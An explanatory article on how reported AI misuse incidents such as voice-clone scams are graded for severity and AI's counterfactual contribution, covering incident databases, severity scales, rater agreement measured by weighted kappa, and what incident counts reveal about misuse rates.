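# Grading the severity of reported AI misuse incidents

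## What it means to grade a reported AI misuse incident

An AI misuse incident is an event in which a person deliberately used an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm or to try to. The best-known cases involve fraud, hacking and propaganda. Lawmakers, police and AI companies mostly learn of incidents second-hand, through complaints, news stories, public databases and company reports. Grading an incident means using these sources to judge its severity and the AI system's counterfactual contribution. Severity is how bad the harm was, or would have been, on a stated scale. Counterfactual contribution, also called uplift, is the difference the AI system made compared with the baseline, which is what the same person could have done with the best alternative to that system.

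Both judgements depend on how much of the original event the report records. An invented case shows where facts get lost or added.

### From a phone call to a speech

In an invented case, Ruth, a retired teacher of 76, answers the phone to a sobbing young man who calls her Grandma and says that police have arrested him after a car crash. A second man comes on the line as his lawyer and asks for bail. Ruth wires $12,000. Her grandson calls that evening, safe at home, and she files a complaint the same night. The next morning her bank recovers $7,000. Although an investigator would seldom learn this, the sobbing man was an accomplice using his own voice, and the gang's only AI tool was a chatbot, which it used to tidy the English of a script that had worked for years.

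| Stage | AI's part in the fraud | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A chatbot polished an old script | $5,000 |
| Ruth's complaint | "They must have used AI to copy his voice" | $12,000 |
| Local news story | A cloned voice, stated as fact | $12,000 |
| Database entry | An unknown voice-cloning system, alleged | $12,000 |
| Legislator's speech | Voice clones, with Ruth as the example | $893 million nationally |

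Ruth made the first addition herself, and it closely resembles a real case. In February 2020, a Philadelphia lawyer got a call from someone he was certain was his son. He was driving to the bank to send $9,000 when he learned that his son was fine. In his *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, the lawyer (Schildhorn, 2023) called voice cloning the "only conclusion I can come up with". A Montreal man whose mother received a similar call reasoned the same way, telling CTV News in *AI suspected in new grandparent scams in Montreal* that "It had to have been AI."

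Either man may be right, but people are not reliable at recognizing a cloned voice by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person in roughly four trials out of five. They identified AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, whose experiments used unfamiliar voices, raises the possibility that people who know a speaker well may be harder to fool. Even so, Ruth would have to rule out a human impostor, and human impostors were fooling people long before cloning tools were common. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reported for 2018 that people had lost $41 million in twelve months to callers posing as relatives or friends. Among victims aged 70 and over who mailed cash, the median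 loss was $9,000.

The FBI then counts Ruth's complaint in its statistics. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and the report's "AI Related" label means only that a complaint refers to AI. The label covers 22,364 of about a million complaints in 2025, and $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses. Ruth's complaint would get the label for the wrong reason. If she had not mentioned AI, it would not have been labelled, even though the gang used a chatbot. Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the labelled losses, about 71%, and the label is an especially poor sign of AI use in these cases. Some fraudsters lure investors by promising that an AI will trade for them, as Winters (2026) told the Senate on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. A complaint about such a pitch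 refers to AI even if the fraudster used none.

News writers tend to state AI's involvement more firmly than the FBI does. The FBI wrote of investment losses with a "reported AI-nexus", but iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud". Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), a story about letters to four voice-cloning firms, describes the full $893 million as lost "to AI-related scams". Yet the FBI's chapter on AI put losses to "distress" scams, the kind that caught Ruth, at just over $5 million. Fraudsters also use cloned voices in investment and business email fraud, so the $5 million doesn't cover all losses from voice cloning. The $893 million doesn't show that total either, because it isn't limited to scams that used cloned voices.

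The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers edit, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that an event is usually admitted if someone alleges that it meets the criteria. This rule is reasonable for a collection of allegations, and it misleads only readers who treat the entries as findings. Later researchers introduced labels for how well established a causal claim is, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). A second collection, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes in clusters of news articles and sorts them with language models. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*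 (2026) reports that the monitor's filters also let through composite stories and articles that explain a general pattern. A feature on "the wave of AI grandparent scams" that includes Ruth's case could therefore be entered as a separate event.

By the last stage, the allegations have been added up into a national total. In July 2026 the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Unveil AI Report* gave the FBI's figure as "$893 million tied to AI-enabled scams". At that day's hearing, Scott (2026) said in *Chairman's Opening Remarks* that AI had made existing scams more effective and lowered the barrier to entry. He did not estimate how much scammers would have taken without AI, but he said that understanding "has to come first" and pointed to his bill for a National Academies study.

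Risk researchers call this kind of drift social amplification. *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors* says that each person or institution that passes a message on strengthens some signals and weakens others. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* notes that people also tend to pass on what fits the view they already hold. Facts can go missing from Ruth's story without anyone lying. The chatbot is missing because she had no way of knowing about it, and the recovered $7,000 because she filed before the bank called.

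### Five questions

A grader can undo much of this by answering five questions separately, each on its own evidence.

1. **Did the event happen?** Phone and bank records settle this for Ruth. Many reports offer nothing comparable.
2. **Was AI used?** This is AI attribution: the judgement that AI was used in an event and played a stated part in it. The stated part matters, since "AI was used" is true of Ruth's case and "AI cloned the voice" is false. Who carried out the event is a separate judgement, actor attribution, and a grader can be sure of one and ignorant of the other.
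3. **How bad was the harm?** Ruth lost $5,000, and had a terrible afternoon.
4. **What would have happened without the AI?** The gang would have read out the old script, and Ruth would very probably have paid.
5. **How typical is the case?** One vivid story cannot answer this. A rate needs a denominator, called exposure: the amount of use or contact that gives harm an opportunity to occur.

Official totals are rarely evidence of what would have happened without AI, even when speakers use them that way. Winters told the Senate that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dated to the end of 2023. The FBI totals he cited are $3.5 billion for 2019, $6.9 billion for 2021, $12.5 billion for 2023 and $20.9 billion for 2025. Losses grew by a factor of about 2.0 over the first two years, 1.8 over the next two and 1.7 over the last two, so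 proportional growth slowed slightly even as the dollar increases got larger. These totals don't rule out a contribution from AI, because growth might have slowed much more without it, but they do show that losses were already growing fast before the end of 2023. Winters acknowledged as much when he compared AI to kerosene and said "the fire was already there".

### Misuse, accident and the OECD's terms

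Misuse differs from an accident in that it is intentional. If a bank's fraud-detection model wrongly freezes a customer's account and she cannot pay for her medicine, the model has harmed her, but nobody has misused it. Realised harm has occurred, while potential harm is harm that could have followed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but was stopped or failed.

The most widely borrowed vocabulary comes from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and starts from the distinction between actual and potential harm.

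| OECD term | Meaning | A version of Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of human or other protected rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment | She loses $5,000 |
| Serious AI incident | The same causes lead to a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious breach of rights; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment | She loses her home and savings |
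| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources | A wave of fraud closes a region's banks |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Her bank blocks the transfer |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | Police find a working scheme to empty pension accounts before anyone runs it |

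Every disaster is a serious incident, and every serious incident is an incident. Hazards include both near misses and risks where no event has occurred. Financial loss counts as harm to property.

Three features of these definitions matter for grading. First, "use" covers both intentional and unintentional misuse, so a grader interested in misuse has to separate fraud from honest error in a count of OECD incidents. Second, Perset and Aranda left seriousness to each jurisdiction as "highly context-dependent". Their annex lists eleven dimensions of harm, including reversibility, geographic scale and recurrence, but sets no thresholds, so the loss of a home might count as serious in one country and not in another. Third, the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" includes no explicit test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Read loosely, it covers Ruth's case because the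 polished script was part of the chain of events, but a strict reading that requires the AI to have made a difference would exclude it.

Other bodies define incidents differently, and laws add their own thresholds. The OECD would class Schildhorn's call, if AI was involved, as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database would class it as an incident because it includes near harm. The framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) records harm that occurred separately from harm that may occur, and left severity to later versions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still listed the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as an open question.

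A grader can proceed without agreement by recording realised and potential harm in separate columns. Schildhorn's realised loss was zero and his potential loss was $9,000. The grader should also record how likely the potential harm was. A transfer that a bank clerk stops at the counter may threaten the same sum as a scam email that lands unread in a spam folder, but the transfer came far closer to succeeding.

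### Why severity and contribution come apart

Severity describes what happened, while counterfactual contribution compares that with what would have happened at the baseline. The size of the harm alone therefore doesn't determine the counterfactual contribution. Four more invented cases cover the combinations of the two.

An incident can involve severe harm to which the AI contributed little. For example, a criminal compound takes $400,000 from a widower through a fake investment site, and its workers use a chatbot to correct their spelling. The FBI describes organised groups in Southeast Asia that run such schemes with the forced labour of trafficking victims. A compound with that workforce could have stolen the money without the chatbot.

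An AI can contribute a lot to an incident that causes only minor harm. For example, a teenager who cannot program has an AI agent break into a chess club's website and deface it. The club restores the page within an hour, but the teenager could not have done it without the agent.

Some incidents combine severe harm with a large contribution from the AI. For example, a man with no staff and no foreign languages uses an AI system to hold thousands of simultaneous conversations in six languages, and steals $20 million. Before such systems existed, he would have needed a scam compound to do this.

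*Minor harm, small contribution.* A thief asks a chatbot to write a fake parcel-delivery message like the thousands already circulating, and one recipient loses $40.

"Large" here refers to the share of the outcome that depended on the AI. An AI system can account for at most $40 of a $40 theft, but its share still matters to policy because the ability that let a teenager deface a chess club's page may let others attack something more important. The chess club case is therefore a better early warning than the widower's, even though the widower suffered far more, and a single combined score would hide this difference.

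### Inflation and deflation

A grader can err by making a threat look larger than the evidence available at the time supported (inflation) or smaller (deflation). Later evidence does not turn honest caution into deflation. A grader who called Ruth's voice clone unproven would not have deflated the case, even if police had later found cloning software.

Inflated severity grades misdirect money and law. A legislator who attributes $893 million in losses to voice cloning will expect large savings from rules on voice-cloning companies. If gangs can do nearly as well with a sobbing accomplice, those rules will barely reduce losses but will still burden legitimate users of the software. Schildhorn recommended that bank tellers ask customers about unusual cash withdrawals. This works whether the voice is cloned or human, but a debate about cloning can easily draw attention away from it. *Media,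 Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* lists liability, insurance and lost trust in institutions among the indirect consequences of amplified risks.

Grading incidents too low leaves people without a defence they could have had. When Schildhorn called the Philadelphia police, they declined to get involved because he had lost no money, and near misses handled this way disappear from official records. Many of the victims who later contacted him were too embarrassed to go public. Winters put the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported sum, although his total of up to $148 billion for 2025 matches only the bottom of that range. If an AI-driven method is spreading through unreported cases, banks and legislators will learn of it late.

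Correcting for one error can produce the other. The FBI compared the $632 million of investment losses with a reported AI link to the total of more than $8 billion, and concluded that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters used no AI, and complaints alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Ruth's file contains both errors, since it overstates the cloned voice and omits the chatbot. They do not cancel out, because a rule for voice-cloning companies would do nothing about a script.

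## How incident databases score severity, and how far raters agree

Three public collections cover AI incidents of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. Cases can enter these collections without anyone grading their severity. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the data fields of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found no severity field in either. Two outside projects have graded entries in the AI Incident Database. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, used human annotators, and a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a large language model.

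### What gets into each database

| Database | What it covers | Who decides | Is an allegation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, plus "issues", where the harm has yet to occur or come to light | Anyone can submit a public report; editors review submissions and also search for cases | Yes, by rule |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software groups and sorts news articles; as of September 2024 the public could not submit cases | In effect, if news outlets report it |
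| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents, issues and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | The public can submit cases; a small independent team maintains the list | In practice, since some entries are lawsuits |

AIAAIC is the most inclusive database. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, while the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents. Agarwal and Nene objected to several AIAAIC entries, including one about smog from gas turbines that power an xAI data centre and another about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. Both may be real harms, but neither resulted from an AI system or its misuse.

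Editors of the AI Incident Database work from news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, write that some facts about a case cannot be known, such as whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The database's core editing method has no way to mark this kind of doubt. An add-on classification, Goals, Methods, and Failures, labels each finding as known or potential, but it covers technical failures and suits misuse badly, because a deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake has worked as intended.

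Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and other entries for whole Russian disinformation campaigns. Paeth and colleagues attribute some of this variation to journalists, who merge separate events into one story and drop the details that would distinguish them. How editors divide incidents distorts counts and also affects severity scores, because a grader scores whatever the entry contains.

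### CSET's two editions

The first edition of CSET's taxonomy, from 2021, gave each incident an overall severity grade. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists five grades: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. From "minor" upwards, the definitions give a near miss the same grade as the harm itself. "Severe", for example, covers incidents that gravely injured or killed a small number of people, or almost did.

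Annotators applied the first edition to 100 incidents. They graded 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe, and marked 16 as unclear. In a separate field, they recorded whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred, and marked 44 incidents as unclear. In many cases, they graded an incident's severity without being able to tell whether the harm had happened.

The counts are also inconsistent. Annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents, and the definitions put any death at "severe" or "critical". But they graded only six incidents as severe, and the five listed grades account for all but one of the 100 incidents, so at most seven could have been graded severe or critical. At least one fatal incident must therefore have received a lower grade or an "unclear". There may have been a good reason, such as doubt about whether the AI system had anything to do with the death,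 but the grades alone don't show it.

The second edition dropped the overall grade. Instead, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as an injury, lost money or a damaged car, is material, so an outsider can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as a violation of rights or the spread of hateful content, usually can't be observed directly. Annotators recorded whether tangible harm had happened, had nearly happened or could plausibly happen in future. They did not try to separate actual from potential intangible harm, because that was too hard to do from news reports.

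CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about death and disagreed more often about intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Scottish football club whose AI-controlled camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for the viewers, and others would say the referee suffered emotional harm.

The second edition also has a stricter causal test than the OECD's "directly or indirectly leads to". The AI need not be the sole cause, but the harm "would not have occurred" without its behaviour. The real event in Ruth's case fails this test, though the version in her complaint, with a cloned voice, could pass. The test is a yes-or-no version of counterfactual contribution, and an annotator who has only news reports will often have to guess the answer.

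Two annotators classified every incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the labels and checked a random selection before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The database also publishes each annotator's labels, which is unusual and lets outsiders measure the disagreement. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) raises the same concern about incident databases in general and recommends regular audits for misclassified entries.

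CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The second edition of its labels has no severity grade, but annotators recorded quantities such as the number of people injured or the size of a loss. A user can work out a rough severity grade from these for tangible harm, but not for intangible harm.

In a later CSET study, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. In 48 of them, the reports did not show whether someone had misused an ordinary AI product or had used a system that its developer built to do harm. A grader can still score the severity of such a case, but it is much harder to say which company could have prevented it.

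### The MIT scale, step by step

The MIT AI Incident Tracker replaces the annotators with a language model. Simon Mylius built it as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it now belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose page *How is AI harming us?* gives its size as 1,600 incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described how the original version worked:

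1. The software gathers all the reports that the AI Incident Database holds on one incident and sends them to the model, at that time a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.
2. In this first call, the model summarises the incident, lists the reported harms by category, and labels the type of risk and its cause.
3. In a second call, the model receives only the structured list of harms and scores the severity of each category.
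4. The software stores the scores with a short justification for each decision, and a confidence rating that reflects whether the reports contained enough information.

The second call leaves out the original commentary because Mylius found that it contributed to misclassifications. This may be because reporters can overstate or understate harm, for example by describing a $900 theft as devastating. However, if the first call gets a fact wrong, the second can't check it against the original text.

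Scores ran from 0 to 10 until June 2025, when the AI Incident Tracker (2025) moved to a scale of 1 to 5 and reclassified the whole dataset. The ten categories were physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, published a full set of anchors for these categories in a survey of experts, crediting CSET and Mylius. An anchor is the description that tells a rater what a given score means. Three of the ten columns read, in condensed form:

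| Score | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression; undermining of democratic institutions |
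| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

The financial column is the easiest to apply. Most of its bands span a factor of 100, so a small error in a reported sum rarely changes the score. Ruth's case is an exception, because the $12,000 in her complaint scores 2 but her final loss of $5,000 scores 1. The widower in the previous section, who lost $400,000, would score 2, the same as Ruth's complaint. The column also has a gap between levels 4 and 5, where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

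How editors draw the boundaries of an incident can change the score more than any of this. Suppose a gang defrauds 500 people of $5,000 each. If editors record each fraud separately, every entry scores 1, but a single entry covering the full $2.5 million loss scores 3. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that some entries in the AI Incident Database contain hundreds of instances of a harm while others contain one.

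Scoring the democratic column takes much more judgement, because level 2 describes what the perpetrators did and level 1 describes how little effect it had. A propaganda network that published thousands of fake articles almost nobody read could reasonably get either score, so two raters may disagree even if both read the reports correctly.

Scores in different categories are not on a common scale. Mylius wrote that he does not claim a level in one category equals the same level in another, so a 4 for money and a 4 for deaths need not be equally bad. MIT FutureTech still told its experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's search page for the tracker includes a preset list of malicious-actor incidents ranked by their highest score in any category. Taking the maximum also ignores moderate harm in several categories at once.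 In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found this gap when they tried a similar scale on real cases.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has since grown from ten categories to 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation. The company Arcola AI runs the model pipeline. A score of 1 still covers both slight harm and no reported harm of that type. A near miss such as Schildhorn's call, in which no money was lost, would presumably score 1 for financial loss, whereas CSET's first edition would have graded it on the loss that nearly occurred. Neither system has a score for how much the AI contributed.

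### How weighted kappa measures agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same score. It overstates the raters' reliability when most cases deserve the same score. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that only one incident has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. Two raters who gave every incident a 1 in that category without reading the reports would agree on every case.

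Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by comparing the raters with chance. The quadratic weighted version also takes account of how far apart two scores are:

**κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²**

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of cases that the first rater scored i and the second scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance if each rater kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. It equals the first rater's count of i times the second rater's count of j, divided by the total number of cases. The scale has k levels. When k is 5, a gap of one level has a weight of 1/16, a gap of two levels 4/16, and a gap of four levels 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

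Suppose two invented raters, Ann and Ben, score ten incidents for financial loss.

| | Incidents 1 to 6 | Incident 7 | Incident 8 | Incident 9 | Incident 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 each | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 each | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared gap | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ann and Ben match on seven of the ten incidents, and the squared gaps between their scores add up to 6. Pairing each of Ann's ten scores with each of Ben's gives 100 pairs whose squared gaps total 88, so ten random pairs would total 8.8 on average. The divisor of 16 appears in both sums and cancels, which leaves κ = 1 − 6/8.8, or about 0.32. The result is low because both raters gave mostly 1s, so chance alone would make them match on 54% of incidents.

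If Ben rereads the report on incident 7 and changes his 3 to a 1, the squared gaps fall to 2 and the chance figure falls to 6.4, so kappa rises to about 0.69. On a widely used set of labels, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so changing one score moves Ann and Ben's agreement from fair to substantial.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which the team compared its model's classifications with those of human reviewers. The team picked ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and classified each incident independently. They followed the same instructions as the model and could not use outside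 information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for every rating.

The team rated five things: severity, the risk level under the European Union's AI Act, and the harm's cause, risk domain and subdomain. The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk. The last three ratings have no natural order, so the team measured agreement on them by exact matches.

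| Rating | Kappa between the two experts | Number of ratings | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 0.31 | 100 (ten incidents, ten categories each) | Fair |
| EU AI Act risk level | 0.56 | 10 | Moderate |

The team then compared eight models with the consensus: four versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two Google models (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4. Several models matched or beat the experts' figure on severity, domain and cause without any change to their instructions, and Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat the severity figure by the widest margins. The models did badly on the EU risk level, where Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than would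 be expected by chance.

To fix this, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all the clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

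### Why the human baseline is a low one

The tracker's website describes its agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". The pilot supports this claim, but readers who assume that experts agree closely will overestimate the tracker's agreement with the consensus. The two experts' kappa for severity was 0.31, which means that their squared disagreements came to 69% of what chance would have produced. A model can match that level of agreement and still differ from the consensus on many cases.

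The comparison also slightly favours the models. The 0.31 figure measures agreement between two experts working separately, while each model's score measures its agreement with the consensus they reached after discussion. Discussion tends to remove slips and misreadings, so the consensus is easier to match than either expert's first attempt. Each expert would probably also have scored above 0.31 against the consensus, because they helped to write it.

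Agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because both experts and all eight models relied on the same reports. If Ruth's case had been in the sample, they might all have agreed on a loss of $12,000 and a cloned voice, and they would all have been wrong. The pilot tests how consistently raters read a report, not the quality of the report itself.

These results don't show that the model is a poor substitute for the experts. If trained people reading the same pages reach only fair agreement, the cause is probably thin reports and loosely worded anchors, and replacing the model with a person would not fix either. The MIT team lists incomplete reports, categories that call for judgement, and differences in the reviewers' experience among the likely reasons for the disagreement.

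### What ten cases cannot show

Only two of the ten incidents came from the malicious-actors domain, one as that domain's representative and one as an extra. Two incidents are far too few to tell whether raters grade misuse such as fraud, hacking or propaganda more or less consistently than they grade other harms, such as a biased hiring tool.

The 100 severity ratings provide less information than ratings of 100 separate cases would, because they cover only ten reports, each scored in ten categories. If a reviewer misunderstands one report, several of its scores may shift together. A single kappa for all ten categories also doesn't show which categories the raters disagreed on. CSET's experience suggests that the disagreement would be concentrated in the intangible categories. If so, the experts may have agreed well on deaths and money but poorly on rights and democracy. A separate kappa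 for each category would be far more useful to a lawmaker deciding whether to trust a financial score.

With one rating per incident, the estimate for the EU risk level can vary as much as Ann and Ben's did. The MIT team acknowledges this, treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, and bases its choice of model on patterns across all five classifications. The ranking of models is still uncertain. Haiku 4.5 was among the best on severity but the least consistent from run to run. Its 69% consistency is an average over all five classifications, though, so it may have been steadier on severity alone.

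The success of the revised instructions is also unproven, because the team wrote the clarifications after seeing where the models went wrong on these ten incidents and then tested them on the same ten. Results on those incidents would usually improve whether or not the clarifications help with new ones. The team plans a larger study and intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for testing. The tracker's results have already appeared in the *2026 World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine.

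In April 2025 Mylius reported an earlier, rougher estimate, based on spot-checks, that about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's. These gaps were more common in the qualitative categories. A few incidents showed much wider disagreement, in some cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. An error rate of 20% and a kappa of 0.31 can describe similar performance, although the error rate sounds better. Ann and Ben, for example, differed by one or two points on 30% of their incidents and had a kappa of 0.32.

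The 20% figure almost certainly refers to the old 0-to-10 scale, on which one point was a tenth of the range. On the present scale, one point is a quarter of the range, and in the financial column it can separate a $500,000 loss from a $50 million one. Mylius did not say how many incidents the spot-checks covered. This evidence is too weak to support a claim that one incident was worse than another because it scored one level higher, but a one-level gap is a reason to compare the facts in the two reports.

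## What counts of incidents reveal about the rate of misuse

Severity grades apply to single incidents, but lawmakers also ask whether misuse is becoming more common. Often the only evidence they have is a count of recorded incidents. That count is the product of three quantities:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded**

Suppose gangs make a million phone calls with cloned voices in one year. Two calls in a thousand succeed, and 5% of the victims complain to the authorities, so officials record 100 complaints. The next year they record 200. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for the doubling.

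| | Calls | Successes per 1,000 calls | Victims | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Year 2: more calls, fewer successes per call, more complaining | 2 million | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2: more calls only | 2 million | 2 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Year 2: more convincing calls | 1 million | 4 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

Complaints can double while each call becomes half as likely to succeed and the number of victims stays the same. If the gangs are only making more calls, phone companies could help by blocking them, but if the calls have become more convincing, it would make more sense to teach families and bank tellers how to check a caller's identity. The last column alone doesn't show which response would help.

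The invented 5% is close to a real estimate. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so today's share may differ. When so few victims complain, a small increase in their willingness to complain can double the count.

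Mengesha and colleagues also describe a real case in which reports nearly doubled while the estimated rate fell. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars. The number of relevant reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The size of that fall depends heavily on the mileage estimate. The April 2026 version of the paper used 78 million and 156 million miles, with slightly lower crash counts, and the rate fell only from 6.7 to 6.3. Within that version's stated margins, the rate could even have risen, if the true mileage was 86 million in 2024 and 145 million in 2025.

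Recording is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate for a public incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would reach the database. The chatbot in Ruth's case would have failed the second filter, while the voice clone she wrongly suspected would have passed it. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims is the most likely to pass all six.

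### Self-driving cars as a test

Few kinds of AI harm have a compulsory record that can be used to check an incident database. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report collisions within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span 74. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

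The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step. One series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Abraham and colleagues checked whether slow news coverage explained the weak correlation by shifting the series by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, and no shift produced a statistically significant one.

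They also sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from the study of epidemics, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The database and the California records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, barely better than chance. Much of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision every month. The two could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months. In the months when both had incidents, they agreed about a third of the time.

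The worst mismatch came in October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the California record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, average incident levels rose over the following six months, though the rise was slight and not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of media coverage. A lawmaker watching the database would not have been able to tell that the cars had been suspended.

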